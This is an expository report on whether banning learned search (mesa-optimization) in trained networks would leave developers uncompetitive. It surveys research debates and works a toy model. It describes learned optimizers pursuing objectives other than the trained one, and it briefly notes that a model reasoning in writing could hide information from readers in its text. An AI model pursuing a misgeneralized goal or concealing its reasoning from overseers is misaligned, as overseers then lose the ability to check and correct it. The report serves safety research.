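# The competitive cost of keeping learned optimization out of trained AI systems

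## What learned optimization is, and what doing without it would mean

Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Developers choose a network design, a set of training examples or a simulated environment, and a formula that scores the network's outputs. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the scores are good. The trained network may itself work in a similar way, generating several possible answers or plans, scoring them, and outputting the best one. This is called learned optimization. Some AI safety researchers think it could be dangerous, and one proposed remedy is to prevent it from arising at all. If networks with learned optimization perform better than networks without it, developers who adopt this remedy would be at a disadvantage, and competition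 may keep them from adopting it.

### Two kinds of trained network

The usual training procedure is gradient descent. It starts from more or less random weights. It then runs the network on some examples, computes how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the score, repeating these steps many times. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the subject's vocabulary. It calls the training procedure the base optimizer, because the procedure searches among possible settings of the weights, and it calls the score the base objective.

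Gradient descent responds almost entirely to outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training data get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently, so the same training set-up could in principle produce networks with quite different internal computations.

A handful of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly: completing a line when possible, blocking the opponent's when necessary, and a few more for openings and double threats. A network whose weights encode the equivalent of those rules can play perfectly without looking ahead. It is a heuristic policy, a trained mapping from situation to action that does not compare alternatives when it runs.

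A network trained on only one maze can solve it with a stored list of turns, but that list is useless in an unfamiliar maze. A rule such as "keep one hand on the wall" works in many mazes, though often by a long route, and fails in some. To find a short path through an unfamiliar maze, a network would do better to extend several routes on an internal map, drop the dead ends and keep the shortest. A network that works this way is a learned optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the extra optimizer sits below the training procedure instead of above it. The term refers to the network itself, when the algorithm it runs is a search, and not to a second agent inside it.

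Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN to illustrate what such a network might look like. TreeQN learns by trial and error, and it runs a small tree search over an internal representation of future states before it estimates an action's value. Its designers built that search in, but Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that a flexible enough network could learn something similar through training alone.

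A heuristic policy need not be crude, though. When a problem recurs with small variations, a developer can do the hard computation once, during training, and have the network map each new case directly to an answer. This is called amortization because it spreads the computation used in training over all the later uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes methods of this sort that run many orders of magnitude faster than solving each case anew, though their speed doesn't show how good the answers are on unusual cases. Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasts amortization with "direct" optimization, which computes a response on the spot. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a very large amount of computation, while an amortized player would first have to train on millions of games. Many systems combine the two approaches.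 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ran a tree search but relied on trained networks to suggest moves and to estimate positions without playing them out.

Millidge adds that for some problems the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem, so a developer who tries to train a plain input-to-answer mapping could get a network that searches without noticing. The term "amortized" therefore describes how the developer set up the training, not necessarily what the trained network does when it runs.

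### What counts as search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either. Training has reduced their errors, but the finished network just computes a label without searching.

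In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Evan Hubinger whether a definition based on behaviour would be easier to use, since gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and researchers can say very little about how networks work inside. Hubinger accepted both points but replied that a network with an internal objective and a network with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then differently in new situations, and that we care about what they do in new situations. This seems a good reason to define the term as the paper does, but it makes the definition awkward to apply, because someone has to look inside a network and recognise a search there.

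The worry is that a learned optimizer may search by a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, because its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. In an example from the 2019 paper, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might, in a new maze with blue doors, navigate skilfully to red objects instead.

Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two objectives agree the inner alignment problem. They note that developers might not have to solve it if they could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers. Much depends on what developers would have to prevent, and writers since 2019 have not agreed on what counts as search.

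Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 work, divides optimization into two kinds. Selection generates options explicitly, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best it found. Simulated annealing, a standard algorithm that repeatedly proposes and tests candidate solutions, is a typical case. Control gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies, and can't try ten paths and keep the best. A thermostat is a very simple controller, and a plant is something like a very complicated one. One kind can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller, because it has to play one actual game well and can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by selection, searching through many possibilities.

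The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and Demski doubts that this is the right boundary. Systems seem to him to become agent-like before they contain explicit search. For example, a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formula, yet it has no goal under the 2019 definition. Demski offers no formal boundary of his own and says he remains somewhat confused about the matter. His examples still matter for prevention, because a developer who rules out selection may still be able to train a very capable controller. That makes the rule less of a competitive disadvantage, but perhaps also less protective, since a controller can be aimed at the wrong thing too.

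Other writers use "search" more broadly, for general problem-solving, meaning any process that accepts a problem from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe that people seldom search by listing whole solutions and grading them. Someone planning a long journey can see that any workable plan will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, and can settle that much before working out the details of the destination. A chess player looks for threats because every successful plan has to deal with them. Both work on the constraints of the problem, and so rule out most possible plans without considering them one by one. NicholasKees and janus suspect that a trained network might do the same. They also report that people in the field disagree even about whether natural selection and gradient descent count as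 search.

So a network that plans by narrowing down constraints might comply with a rule against search in the narrow sense but break one against search in the wide sense. Two people who disagree about whether AI systems can do without search may both be right if they mean different things by it. From here on, "search" has the narrow sense of generating several candidate answers or plans, evaluating them and choosing one. Search in this sense is easier to test for, and the competitive disadvantage of doing without it is easier to estimate.

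### Three different prohibitions

Even with the word fixed, "no search" could mean at least three things, and the debate often runs them together.

One rule bars the network from generating and comparing candidates within a single pass, which is one run of an input through its layers. The rule does not restrict the program that calls the network. The resulting competitive disadvantage is the difference in performance between a network that searches internally and one that does not, with both working unaided.

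Another proposal still bans learned optimization inside the network but deliberately adds search around it, as game engines do. Programmers write a tree search that steps through moves and replies, and the trained network only estimates which moves are promising and how good a position is. Hubinger and colleagues describe the best chess, Go and shogi programs of 2019 this way. The programmers know what the search procedure is, although the estimates that guide it still come from training. The relevant comparison is now between the whole system and a rival that also has search inside its network, and the competitive disadvantage could be much smaller than under the network-only rule.

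The strictest version forbids all search, including the tree search and having a model produce several answers and keeping the best. It leaves only a heuristic policy that answers by itself. These differences affect how to interpret the evidence. If a chess engine plays worse without its tree search, that shows how much the total ban hurts performance in chess, but it provides very little evidence about whether the network inside the engine needs to search.

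Language models that reason in writing are hard to place in this scheme. Each pass through the network produces a small piece of text, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Millidge therefore distinguishes optimizers that form within a pass from those that form across several linked passes. A model can write down three approaches to a problem, assess each and pick one, even if no single pass contains any search. But the model learned this procedure in training; no programmer wrote it. Someone who fears any search shaped by training will therefore want to count it as search inside the network. If the fear is of plans that nobody can see, one may be content to count it as outside, because people can read the text, although Millidge mentions that a model could encode extra information there for later passes to use, in which case reading it would not be enough.

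### What the cost is, and who disputes it

The extra burden of making an AI system safer is usually called the alignment tax. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* includes lost performance, added money and effort during development, and delay before release. The *Alignment Tax* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, measures the tax relative to building an unaligned alternative. It ranges from no loss, which leaves no reason to build the alternative, to the loss of all performance. Leike proposes expressing lost performance as the extra computing the safer system needs, each time someone uses it, to match the alternative. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. In this report, the safer system is one without learned search, and the alternative is the best system a developer could train without that restriction.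 Producing two answers and keeping the better one is itself a small search, so a developer under the total ban could not make up the loss that way.

There are three views on how much competitiveness a developer would lose by doing without learned search. The first is that the loss would be too great, because search helps with varied and unfamiliar problems, and a developer who gives it up will lose to one who does not. The second is that heuristics can keep up, because enough training can do in advance most of what search would do when the system is used. The third is that AI systems should be allowed to search as much as they need to, but only through procedures that programmers write and place outside the learned network.

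They disagree on four questions. Do varied tasks, and the need to handle new ones, lead training to produce learned optimizers? How closely can a network that computes its answer in a single pass match the performance of one that searches? Can developers prevent learned search at all, and what other abilities would their networks lose along with it? How large a loss can a developer accept while competitors accept none?

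## The case that doing without it costs too much

People who think a ban on learned search would put developers at too great a competitive disadvantage mainly argue that developers want AI systems to do many kinds of work, including work nobody foresaw during training. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Hubinger gave two reasons to expect training to produce search: it generalizes really well, and it is a relatively simple procedure. Both reasons come from the 2019 paper, which supports the one about generalization with a small mathematical model. Putting numbers into the model also gives a rough idea of how the disadvantage from a ban would change as tasks become more varied.

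### Counting optimization in bits

Hubinger and colleagues first measure how much optimizing a process does by counting how many times it halves the set of options. Each halving is one bit. Picking a single policy (a complete rule for what to do in each situation) out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because ten halvings of 1,024 leave one. Picking any one of the best four takes only eight bits.

Counting halvings fits a game of twenty questions better than it fits gradient descent, which never has a list of networks to cross off. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of their work online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a reader asked how many times gradient descent halves anything. A workable answer from the discussion was to estimate what fraction of all possible weight settings would score at least as well as the trained network, then count the halvings needed to reach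 that fraction. If one setting in a million does as well, training has supplied about 20 bits. The commenter who proposed this admitted that the sizes of such infinite sets can't strictly be compared this way, so it is more useful for thinking about optimization than for measuring it.

To guarantee a given level of performance, a process has to keep halving the set of possible policies until even the worst one left is good enough. Each halving takes one bit, so the guarantee requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply them when it runs by comparing possible actions. Hubinger and colleagues observe that for many systems of the time, developers used vastly more computation for training than for running the system, which favoured supplying the bits in training. They use their model to examine when that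 stops being the better choice.

### A model of varied tasks

Suppose an environment contains N different tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend in total, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Some of those bits go into making the network able to search. Let x be the number of bits that the network then supplies for itself whenever it meets a task, and let f(x) be the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can do so. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's ready-made responses. Because the tasks have nothing in common, training has to divide these bits among all N of them. Each task therefore gets a total of

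(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at whichever x makes this total largest, without spending more than P on the search.

Tuning has to be divided among the N tasks, while a bit of search helps with whichever task comes up. Training therefore does best to keep improving the search until one more bit of it would take N bits of training. With few tasks, training reaches that point early and puts nearly all its effort into heuristics. With very many, it puts most of its effort into search.

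The 2019 paper gives no numbers for the formula. The numbers below are this report's own illustration and assume P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search takes more to build than the one before.

| Number of tasks (N) | Bits of search (x) | Training bits spent on building the search | Total bits per task with search | Total bits per task without search | Extra training needed to close the gap |
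|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 125 | 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 900% |

With 100 tasks, for example, building the search takes 2,500 bits. The other 7,500 give each task 75 bits of tuning, and the search adds 50. With 1,000 tasks, the formula alone gives 500 bits of search, but building that would take 250,000 training bits. The budget allows at most x = 100, which uses all of it and leaves nothing for tuning.

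The last column gives the alignment tax in this imaginary world, which is the extra training a developer needs to reach the same total per task without learned search. The extra is negligible for ten tasks and a quarter for a hundred, but for a thousand the developer needs ten times as much training as a competitor. In this model, a ban on learned search therefore adds almost nothing to the training needed for a narrow product and a ruinous amount for a very general one.

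However, the model gives no way to convert bits into performance. If ten bits are enough to do each of the thousand tasks acceptably, the other ninety add little. If each task needs fifty, the network without search fails at all of them, so a ban hurts performance most when the tasks are both demanding and varied.

The table also leaves out new tasks, since it assumes that every task appeared in training. The tuning doesn't help with a task unlike any in training. In the case with 100 tasks, the network with search would still apply its 50 bits to such a task, while the network without search would apply none. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a network that searches can adjust to a new situation immediately, whereas training can only correct a heuristic after the fact. Developers who sell general-purpose systems can't list in advance what their customers will ask for, so performance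 on new tasks may matter more to them than the averages in the table.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the problem by building many narrow AI services, which together could do everything a general system could and might still be competitive. Their own model gives little reason to expect this. If a developer splits the thousand tasks among a hundred networks with ten tasks each, and splits the training budget too, each task still gets ten bits. Giving every network the full 10,000 bits would take a hundred times as much training. Narrow services make learned search less useful to each network, but in the model they don't make up for the performance lost without it.

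### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions. One of those assumptions has an enormous effect on how much a ban would hurt competitiveness, while some of the others have little.

Most real tasks overlap, but the formula assumes that they have nothing in common. Somebody who has learned to write a clear letter has learned much of what it takes to write a clear report. A commenter on the 2019 text gave the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, which did well on many tasks using the same policy of predicting text. The commenter also mentioned pre-training, in which developers train a network on very broad data so that it can later learn a specific task from few examples. Variety doesn't dilute pre-training in the way the formula requires.

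It is easy to adjust the illustration. Suppose that a share s of the tuning bits helps with every task and that training has to divide only the rest. The total for each task becomes

(P − f(x)) × (s + (1 − s)/N) + x.

In the worst row of the table, with 1,000 tasks, the ban removed 90% of the total. If just 1% of the tuning carries over to every task, the total is about 133 bits with search and 110 without, so the ban lowers it by 17%. If 10% carries over, the totals are about 1,011 and 1,009, a reduction of a quarter of one percent, which is close to the result for ten unrelated tasks. Adding more tasks then makes little difference, because even an unlimited number has only the effect of 1/s unrelated tasks, where s is the share of tuning that carries over. That is 100 tasks when s is 1% and 10 when s is 10%.

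A little common structure among tasks removes most of the disadvantage of tuned responses, provided they can use that structure. But sometimes tasks share a method for finding the answer while the answers themselves have nothing in common. A commenter on the 2019 text invented a game that is an extreme example. In its one-player version, the game begins with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B to the end, and a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 then replaces the string with a new one that has no recognizable relation to it. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves should win, so a player who can run the function in advance will usually find a winning sequence after a try or two, while one who can't has roughly even odds and doesn't improve with practice.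 Few jobs are much like this game, but many resemble it in part. For example, two computer programs may have bugs that aren't similar in any useful way, even though the same method of investigation would find both.

Another assumption is that search takes no computation. Hubinger and colleagues note only that x must have some maximum, because a network has limited computing power. If the network tries candidates at random and keeps the best, each further bit doubles the number it has to try. Ten bits take about a thousand candidates, twenty take about a million, and a hundred would take more than 10^30, which puts the last row of the table far out of reach. Capping x at 20 in that row lowers the total from 100 bits to 29.6, which is still about three times what the network without search gets. Better procedures discard whole groups of candidates at once and gain more from each step, so the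 computation needed for each bit depends heavily on how the network searches. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* goes further, arguing that search uses up computation and memory that a better policy could have used.

The formula also adds tuning bits and search bits as if they were interchangeable, but they add up only if they rule out different options. If tuning has already taught a chess network to ignore moves that throw away its queen, search gains nothing by eliminating them. Even when the two don't overlap, a search bit may be worth more than a tuning bit, because search can use facts that weren't available during training, such as where the walls are in a particular maze. It may also be worth less, because training selects networks by their actual scores, while a network that searches has to select actions by its own estimate of how well they will turn out.

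Finally, the model assumes that the cost of building a search, f(x), doesn't depend on N. The paper justifies this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter called this "blatantly false", because an efficient search relies on knowledge of its subject. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is very hard in general but easy if the connections never form a loop, and a search can exploit that only if it has the relevant knowledge built in. Replying for the authors, one participant agreed that f would vary somewhat with the environment, but maintained that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they need and less in how hard it is to build an optimizer. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended without agreement.

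The outcome of that dispute has only a limited effect on the result. Suppose the number of bits needed to build a search rises in direct proportion to the number of tasks, so that the last row requires ten times x² instead of x². Training can then produce only about 32 bits of search, but that is still more than three times 10. A large fixed requirement matters more. If no search works at all until training has spent 2,500 bits on it, search isn't worthwhile until there are more than 100 tasks. Such a requirement is plausible because gradient descent moves in small steps and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score. Training might therefore never reach a search that would have been useful. In that case, a ban would create no disadvantage relative to the systems competitors actually have, but it would also prevent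 nothing.

### Short procedures and long lists

The argument from compression might apply even to a developer whose product does one narrow thing, for whom the argument from variety has little force. Training tends to select solutions with short descriptions, and some tasks need a policy so complicated that writing it out case by case would take an enormous amount of space. A search procedure can produce the same behaviour with a much shorter description, because the weights need to hold only a way of finding possible actions and a way of scoring them. The network can then work out what to do in each case as it arises. Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out.

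Chess, Go and shogi have vast numbers of possible positions, but one method, a tree search guided by heuristics, plays well from all of them. Learning a method takes less capacity than memorizing answers only when such a method exists. A classifier trained to reproduce random labels would gain nothing, because no procedure shorter than the list of labels will generate them.

Their simplest illustration is a network trained on a single maze. The network could store a list of turns, but that list grows with the length of the route, so a route with 5,000 two-way junctions takes 5,000 bits. A standard path-finding routine fits in perhaps a dozen lines of code, however large the maze. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce the routine, and the network could then solve any maze even though it had trained on only one.

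This suggests that a developer who has to do without search needs a larger network, because the network must store more in its weights to behave equally well, or else must accept one that covers fewer cases. A larger network costs more to run each time someone uses it. A competitor's network that has found the search routine can also solve all the other mazes without extra work.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to real training. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that a procedure which looked for the shortest source code would find an optimizer, but they say this is less clear for realistic training methods. Gradient descent may have a related preference. If a solution depends on only a few of the weights, the others can take almost any value without spoiling it, so the solution occupies a larger region of the possible settings and training is more likely to find it.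 But a solution with short source code may still need many weights. A program can state a loop once and repeat it a thousand times, whereas an ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and may have to learn each repetition separately. The maze routine is short largely because it loops. The argument is therefore more convincing for recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each step, than for networks that have to answer in a single pass. It still has some support for single-pass networks, since *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to search a graph if given the right training examples.

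Evolution is the one case in which something like a training process has clearly produced powerful optimizers, and Hubinger and colleagues use it to illustrate both arguments. Natural selection tunes plants directly, and because its optimization is spread over a wide range of circumstances, the resulting policies are very simple. Animals with nervous systems can respond to the particular situation they are in, and humans can find good policies in environments that none of their ancestors encountered. This ability has given humans an enormous competitive advantage over other species.

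The authors don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, but they call it evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof. They also point out that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and that this bottleneck favors compact designs. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. Evolution may therefore have been under more pressure to produce optimizers than gradient descent is.

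### Search that can take on any goal

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the compression argument into a broader case for what he calls general-purpose search, meaning search in the broad sense of general problem-solving. Such a process only has to solve a broad range of problems in a realistic environment, since solving every conceivable problem would be computationally infeasible. People can evidently do something like this. Wentworth describes an acquaintance whose job involved a long series of dissimilar tasks, most of which he did only once and still did decently.

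An optimization process is valuable partly because it can be given new goals. A route-finding program, for example, works for any two places on its map, so nobody has to write a new one for each journey. A company whose AI system worked this way could let customers set new goals without retraining it. A rival whose system had a separate set of responses for each goal would find that hard to match.

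The process can also call itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might look for a route to Sacramento or San Francisco, then a route onward. Each of these is a smaller problem of the same type, so the same procedure can handle it with a different start and end. A single adjustable procedure thus replaces many fixed ones and takes up less space. Wentworth reasons that varied training problems make generality necessary, and that a preference for compact solutions leads training to achieve it with a few general parts instead of many specialized ones.

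The obvious difficulty with general-purpose search is speed. An efficient search needs heuristics for where to look, and heuristics tend to be specialized. For example, straight-line distance is useful for planning a road trip but not for moderating an online argument. If each new goal required a new set of heuristics, general-purpose search would not be general in practice.

Wentworth has two answers. The first is that general methods for producing heuristics exist. The best understood is problem relaxation, in which the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that is left, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, the planner can ignore the walls, draw a straight line from start to finish, and use the length of that line to decide which openings to try first. Someone who needs to fit in a trip to the grocery store can begin by considering only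 time, and find the few gaps in the calendar that are long enough. They can then pick a gap, choose whichever store is closest at that hour, and make sure the frozen food gets home before it melts.

His other answer is that many heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal. For example, it helps a very busy person to settle on a time first, whether the plan is a meeting, a workout or a film. The same few constraints, such as time, money and the speed of travel, limit most of what anyone tries to do. A planner can also store solutions to common subproblems and reuse them for quite different goals.

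This is a good reply to people who dismiss learned search because proposing and grading whole plans is so inefficient. It shows that much faster kinds of planning exist, though not that gradient descent will find them. It also implies that how much a ban would hurt competitiveness depends heavily on what the ban covers. Wentworth's process is fast largely because it uses knowledge that training could store in advance, including heuristics and solved subproblems. A developer who forbids only generating and comparing candidates keeps all of that, and perhaps the step-by-step narrowing of constraints as well. Wentworth allows that human planning may include some generating and comparing but doubts that it accounts for much of the efficiency. If he is right, and trained networks are similar, forbidding that part alone might do fairly little harm to competitiveness. Forbidding everything he describes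 would mean giving up most of what people call planning, and it is hard to see how a general-purpose system could remain competitive without it.

### Whether the network can judge its options

All of these arguments assume that if a network learns to search, its search will find good actions. A commenter on the 2019 text objected that search generalizes well only if the network accurately knows its options, what would follow from each, and how good those results would be. The commenter thought it extremely unclear that a learned optimizer could do all three well enough, and added that *Selection vs Control* makes similar points.

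The problem is easy to miss in board games. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, has the exact rules of each game, so its tree search can compute exactly what position a move will produce. The commenter contrasted this with the video games Dota and StarCraft, where the programs had no perfect simulator to search with. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the leading systems for those games, didn't use AlphaZero's method, and the commenter said that most of the optimization happened during training. The commenter allowed that these networks might have learned a search of their own that nobody could see.

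Small errors compound over a long plan. If a network predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, a ten-step plan goes as expected about 60% of the time and a thirty-step plan about 21%. Searching harder doesn't necessarily help, because the more candidates a network compares, the more likely it is that the winner scored highly because of a scoring error. In the toy model, some of the x bits then select for the network's own errors. A heuristic policy avoids this particular problem because it can repeat what worked without predicting consequences.

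In another exchange under the 2019 text, a parent described watching a child learn a series of logic puzzles. At first the child used trial and error, backing up whenever a line of play failed. With practice she began to recognize solutions early, sometimes at a glance. When the puzzles changed in a way her intuitions didn't fit, she went back to trial and error. To the parent, this looked like search taking over where heuristics failed, which is what the argument from novelty predicts. The reply was that simulating actions does count as search when people have a model of the system, as they do when they know the rules of a game, but that they usually lack a good model and need something else.

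The objection weakens the argument from novelty more than the argument from variety. A network can meet a thousand different tasks in a world it knows well, and its predictions there may be good enough for search to help a great deal. In unfamiliar situations, heuristics are most likely to fail, but the network's predictions are also least reliable. Search keeps its advantage there only if knowledge of how things work carries over better than knowledge of what to do. It does in mazes, since walls block the way in every maze while the right turns differ. In a negotiation with a stranger, a good general habit may work better than a detailed forecast of what the stranger will say. A ban would therefore probably reduce performance most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where exact rules determine what follows from each step, and less in work that depends on guessing how people will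 react.

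## The case that trained heuristics can keep up

The compression argument compares policies by how much space they take to write down, and ignores how much computation they need to run. In a 2022 essay, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objects that search takes up computation and memory that a trained network could use for a better policy, so training is much less likely to produce search than researchers commonly believe. If he is right, a ban on learned search would often forbid something the developer's networks wouldn't have done anyway.

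### A fixed budget of computation

The standard measure of compactness, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does a given job. It doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of about 3.6 million shuffles for a list of ten items and about 2.4 × 10^18 for a list of twenty.

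Programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this preference has shaped people's expectations of what training will find, since the shortest exact solution to a problem is usually a search with a simple objective. With gradient descent, however, the developer fixes the size of the network beforehand, and training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers at that size. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training would not reward a policy for needing only a tenth of this.

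Any search inside that network has to share a budget of 5 billion operations per input with everything else the network does. Suppose that evaluating one candidate move takes 10 million operations, spread over ten consecutive steps. Even if the network did nothing else, it could evaluate only 500 candidates, which is about nine bits of search in the terms of the toy model. If it used the results of each batch to choose the next, it would have time for five batches. A network that didn't search could use all 5 billion operations to analyze the position and choose a move. Which network plays better will depend on the game, and can't be determined from the length of their descriptions.

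Gradient descent might still prefer short descriptions for some other reason. Vendrov accepts that training very large networks favours simple solutions, but doubts that "simple" means "short". A commenter defended the connection by arguing that simple behaviours take up a larger share of the possible weight settings. Vendrov replied that training finds functions with a small norm, a measure of their overall magnitude, and asked what the short description of GPT-3 would be, given its 175 billion weights. The commenter said "short" was relative and could mean 500 gigabytes. Vendrov thought the commenter's argument needed further assumptions about the networks, and they didn't settle the matter.

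Even if Vendrov is right on that point, he has removed only one reason to expect search. If 500 rough judgments lead to better moves than one careful judgment, the network that searches will score higher, so gradient descent could favour search even without any advantage in compression. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens, and says that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects in realistic environments.

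### Tasks without shortcuts

Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. A policy could beat search only by using some shortcut, and a random maze may not have one. Search is then about as efficient as the alternatives, so even a weak preference for simple solutions could be enough for training to produce it. A ban on learned optimization would do the most harm in these domains. It is hard to say how much valuable work falls within them, because a domain can seem to have no shortcuts until somebody finds one.

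His argument also depends on how developers train networks, since gradient descent currently has no bottleneck like the one DNA imposes on evolution. A bottleneck could appear if developers trained one network across a very large number of scattered computers whose slow connections limited how much information they could exchange. The compression argument would then regain some of its force.

A commenter doubted that anything could be as capable as a human without searching. People can build steam engines without being bred for it over generations, and the commenter didn't see how a bundle of heuristics could do that. Vendrov answered that humans owe their success more to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge over centuries, than to any individual's skill at thinking. The commenter agreed that culture matters but didn't see why that made search matter less. I think the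 commenter's argument is stronger. Imitation explains how an invention spreads, but somebody has to come up with it first, so a developer who wants AI systems to do original research can't rely on imitation alone.

### How much of planning is enumeration

In the comments under the essay, and then in his longer case for general-purpose search, Wentworth's main reply was that efficient search, including human search, rarely enumerates candidates. Gradient descent is a search method in his sense, yet it gets almost all of its efficiency from computing which direction to move in rather than from trying out candidates.

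Vendrov agreed about people, concluding that human reasoning is "not very search-like". A human problem solver might directly evaluate a few dozen possibilities, whereas gradient descent, or the route-finding algorithm A*, typically evaluates millions on a realistic problem. His least search-like example was Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without considering any alternatives. He thought Wentworth's definition covered every optimization process, including Gauss-Jordan elimination, so he adopted Demski's word "selection" for what he meant to avoid confusion.

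By then they mostly agreed. Both expected a capable network to evaluate few complete candidates, so banning selection alone should do little to reduce competitiveness. The fixed-budget argument gives much less reason to think that a network can do without planning in Wentworth's wider sense, since narrowing down constraints may be an efficient way to use a limited number of layers. Another commenter concluded that if networks merely fail to learn selection, this isn't very interesting for safety.

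The remaining uncertainty is about networks that mix heuristics with search. One commenter expected networks to learn a great many heuristics and then use them to guide a small, efficient search. Vendrov thought that networks might already do something like this, but he wouldn't call it very search-like if the heuristics accounted for nearly all of the performance. A small contribution from search can still matter to a developer, though. If the search catches an occasional disastrous move, a network without it may be much less reliable even if its average performance is only slightly worse.

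### A network of fixed size is a fixed circuit

An ordinary network processing an input of a given length in a single pass performs the same number of multiplications and additions whether the problem is easy or hard. In principle, an engineer could build the same computation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two yes-or-no signals into one, with the number of gates roughly proportional to the number of operations. This is also true of a network that has learned to search, because its search has to fit into the same layers.

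If no circuit the size of a single pass through the network can solve a problem, no setting of the weights will solve it, with or without search. If such a circuit exists, it may not use search, and training may not find it. Banning search within a single pass therefore reduces performance only when the best policy training can find at that size uses search.

Search has a clearer advantage when it can run for longer on harder inputs. Suppose one problem in a hundred needs a thousand times as much computation as the rest. A system that can adjust how long it runs will use, on average, about eleven times the computation an easy problem needs. A single-pass network big enough for the hard problem would use a thousand times the computation an easy problem needs on every problem. A language model that reasons in writing can also adjust, because it can run more passes on harder problems.

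A system can use more computation without searching. Long division takes more steps for longer numbers, but it never compares alternatives. A developer who forbids search can still let a system work for longer if the extra steps carry out a direct method. This is enough only if the problem has a direct method and the system can learn it in training.

### Deciding everything in advance

Robotics researchers had a similar argument in the late 1980s. A conventional planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans", in which the designer works out beforehand what to do in every possible situation, so the robot only has to look up its next action. A universal plan is a heuristic policy that covers every situation, although its designers would write or compute it instead of training it.

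The best-known objection came from Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, an article of 1989. Suppose that a robot has n sensors that each read yes or no, and a motors that it can turn on or off. There are then 2^n combinations of readings and (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans. There are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

ways to wire up g gates, because there are 16 kinds of gate with two inputs, and each gate input or motor can take its signal from any gate or sensor. For there to be as many circuits as plans, the number of gates has to grow roughly as 2^n. With a single motor, the formula gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 15 billion for 40, and 7 × 10^27 for 100.

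Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. The estimate also requires the robot's plan to be typical of all possible plans, most of which have no more pattern than a series of coin flips. Under these assumptions, approximate answers don't help much. Ginsberg points out that a circuit that only decides whether to act still needs an exponential number of gates. A similar count shows that the circuit would still need about half as many gates if it could be wrong in a tenth of all situations.

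Ignoring situations that hardly ever arise does help. Ginsberg says he would not try to argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". This concession matters a lot for trained networks, because training concentrates on situations that occur often in the data. He also thinks approximate plans are reasonable for walking or playing a video game, but too inflexible for tasks in which extra thought would improve the result.

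Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to any arbitrary function. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision works because real images are highly structured. Ginsberg himself had noticed that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the count might seem to rule out planning too. He answered that people do figure out what to do, and that programs might do the same as long as the world behaves predictably. Chapman thought that the same predictability would let a designer avoid the enormous table.

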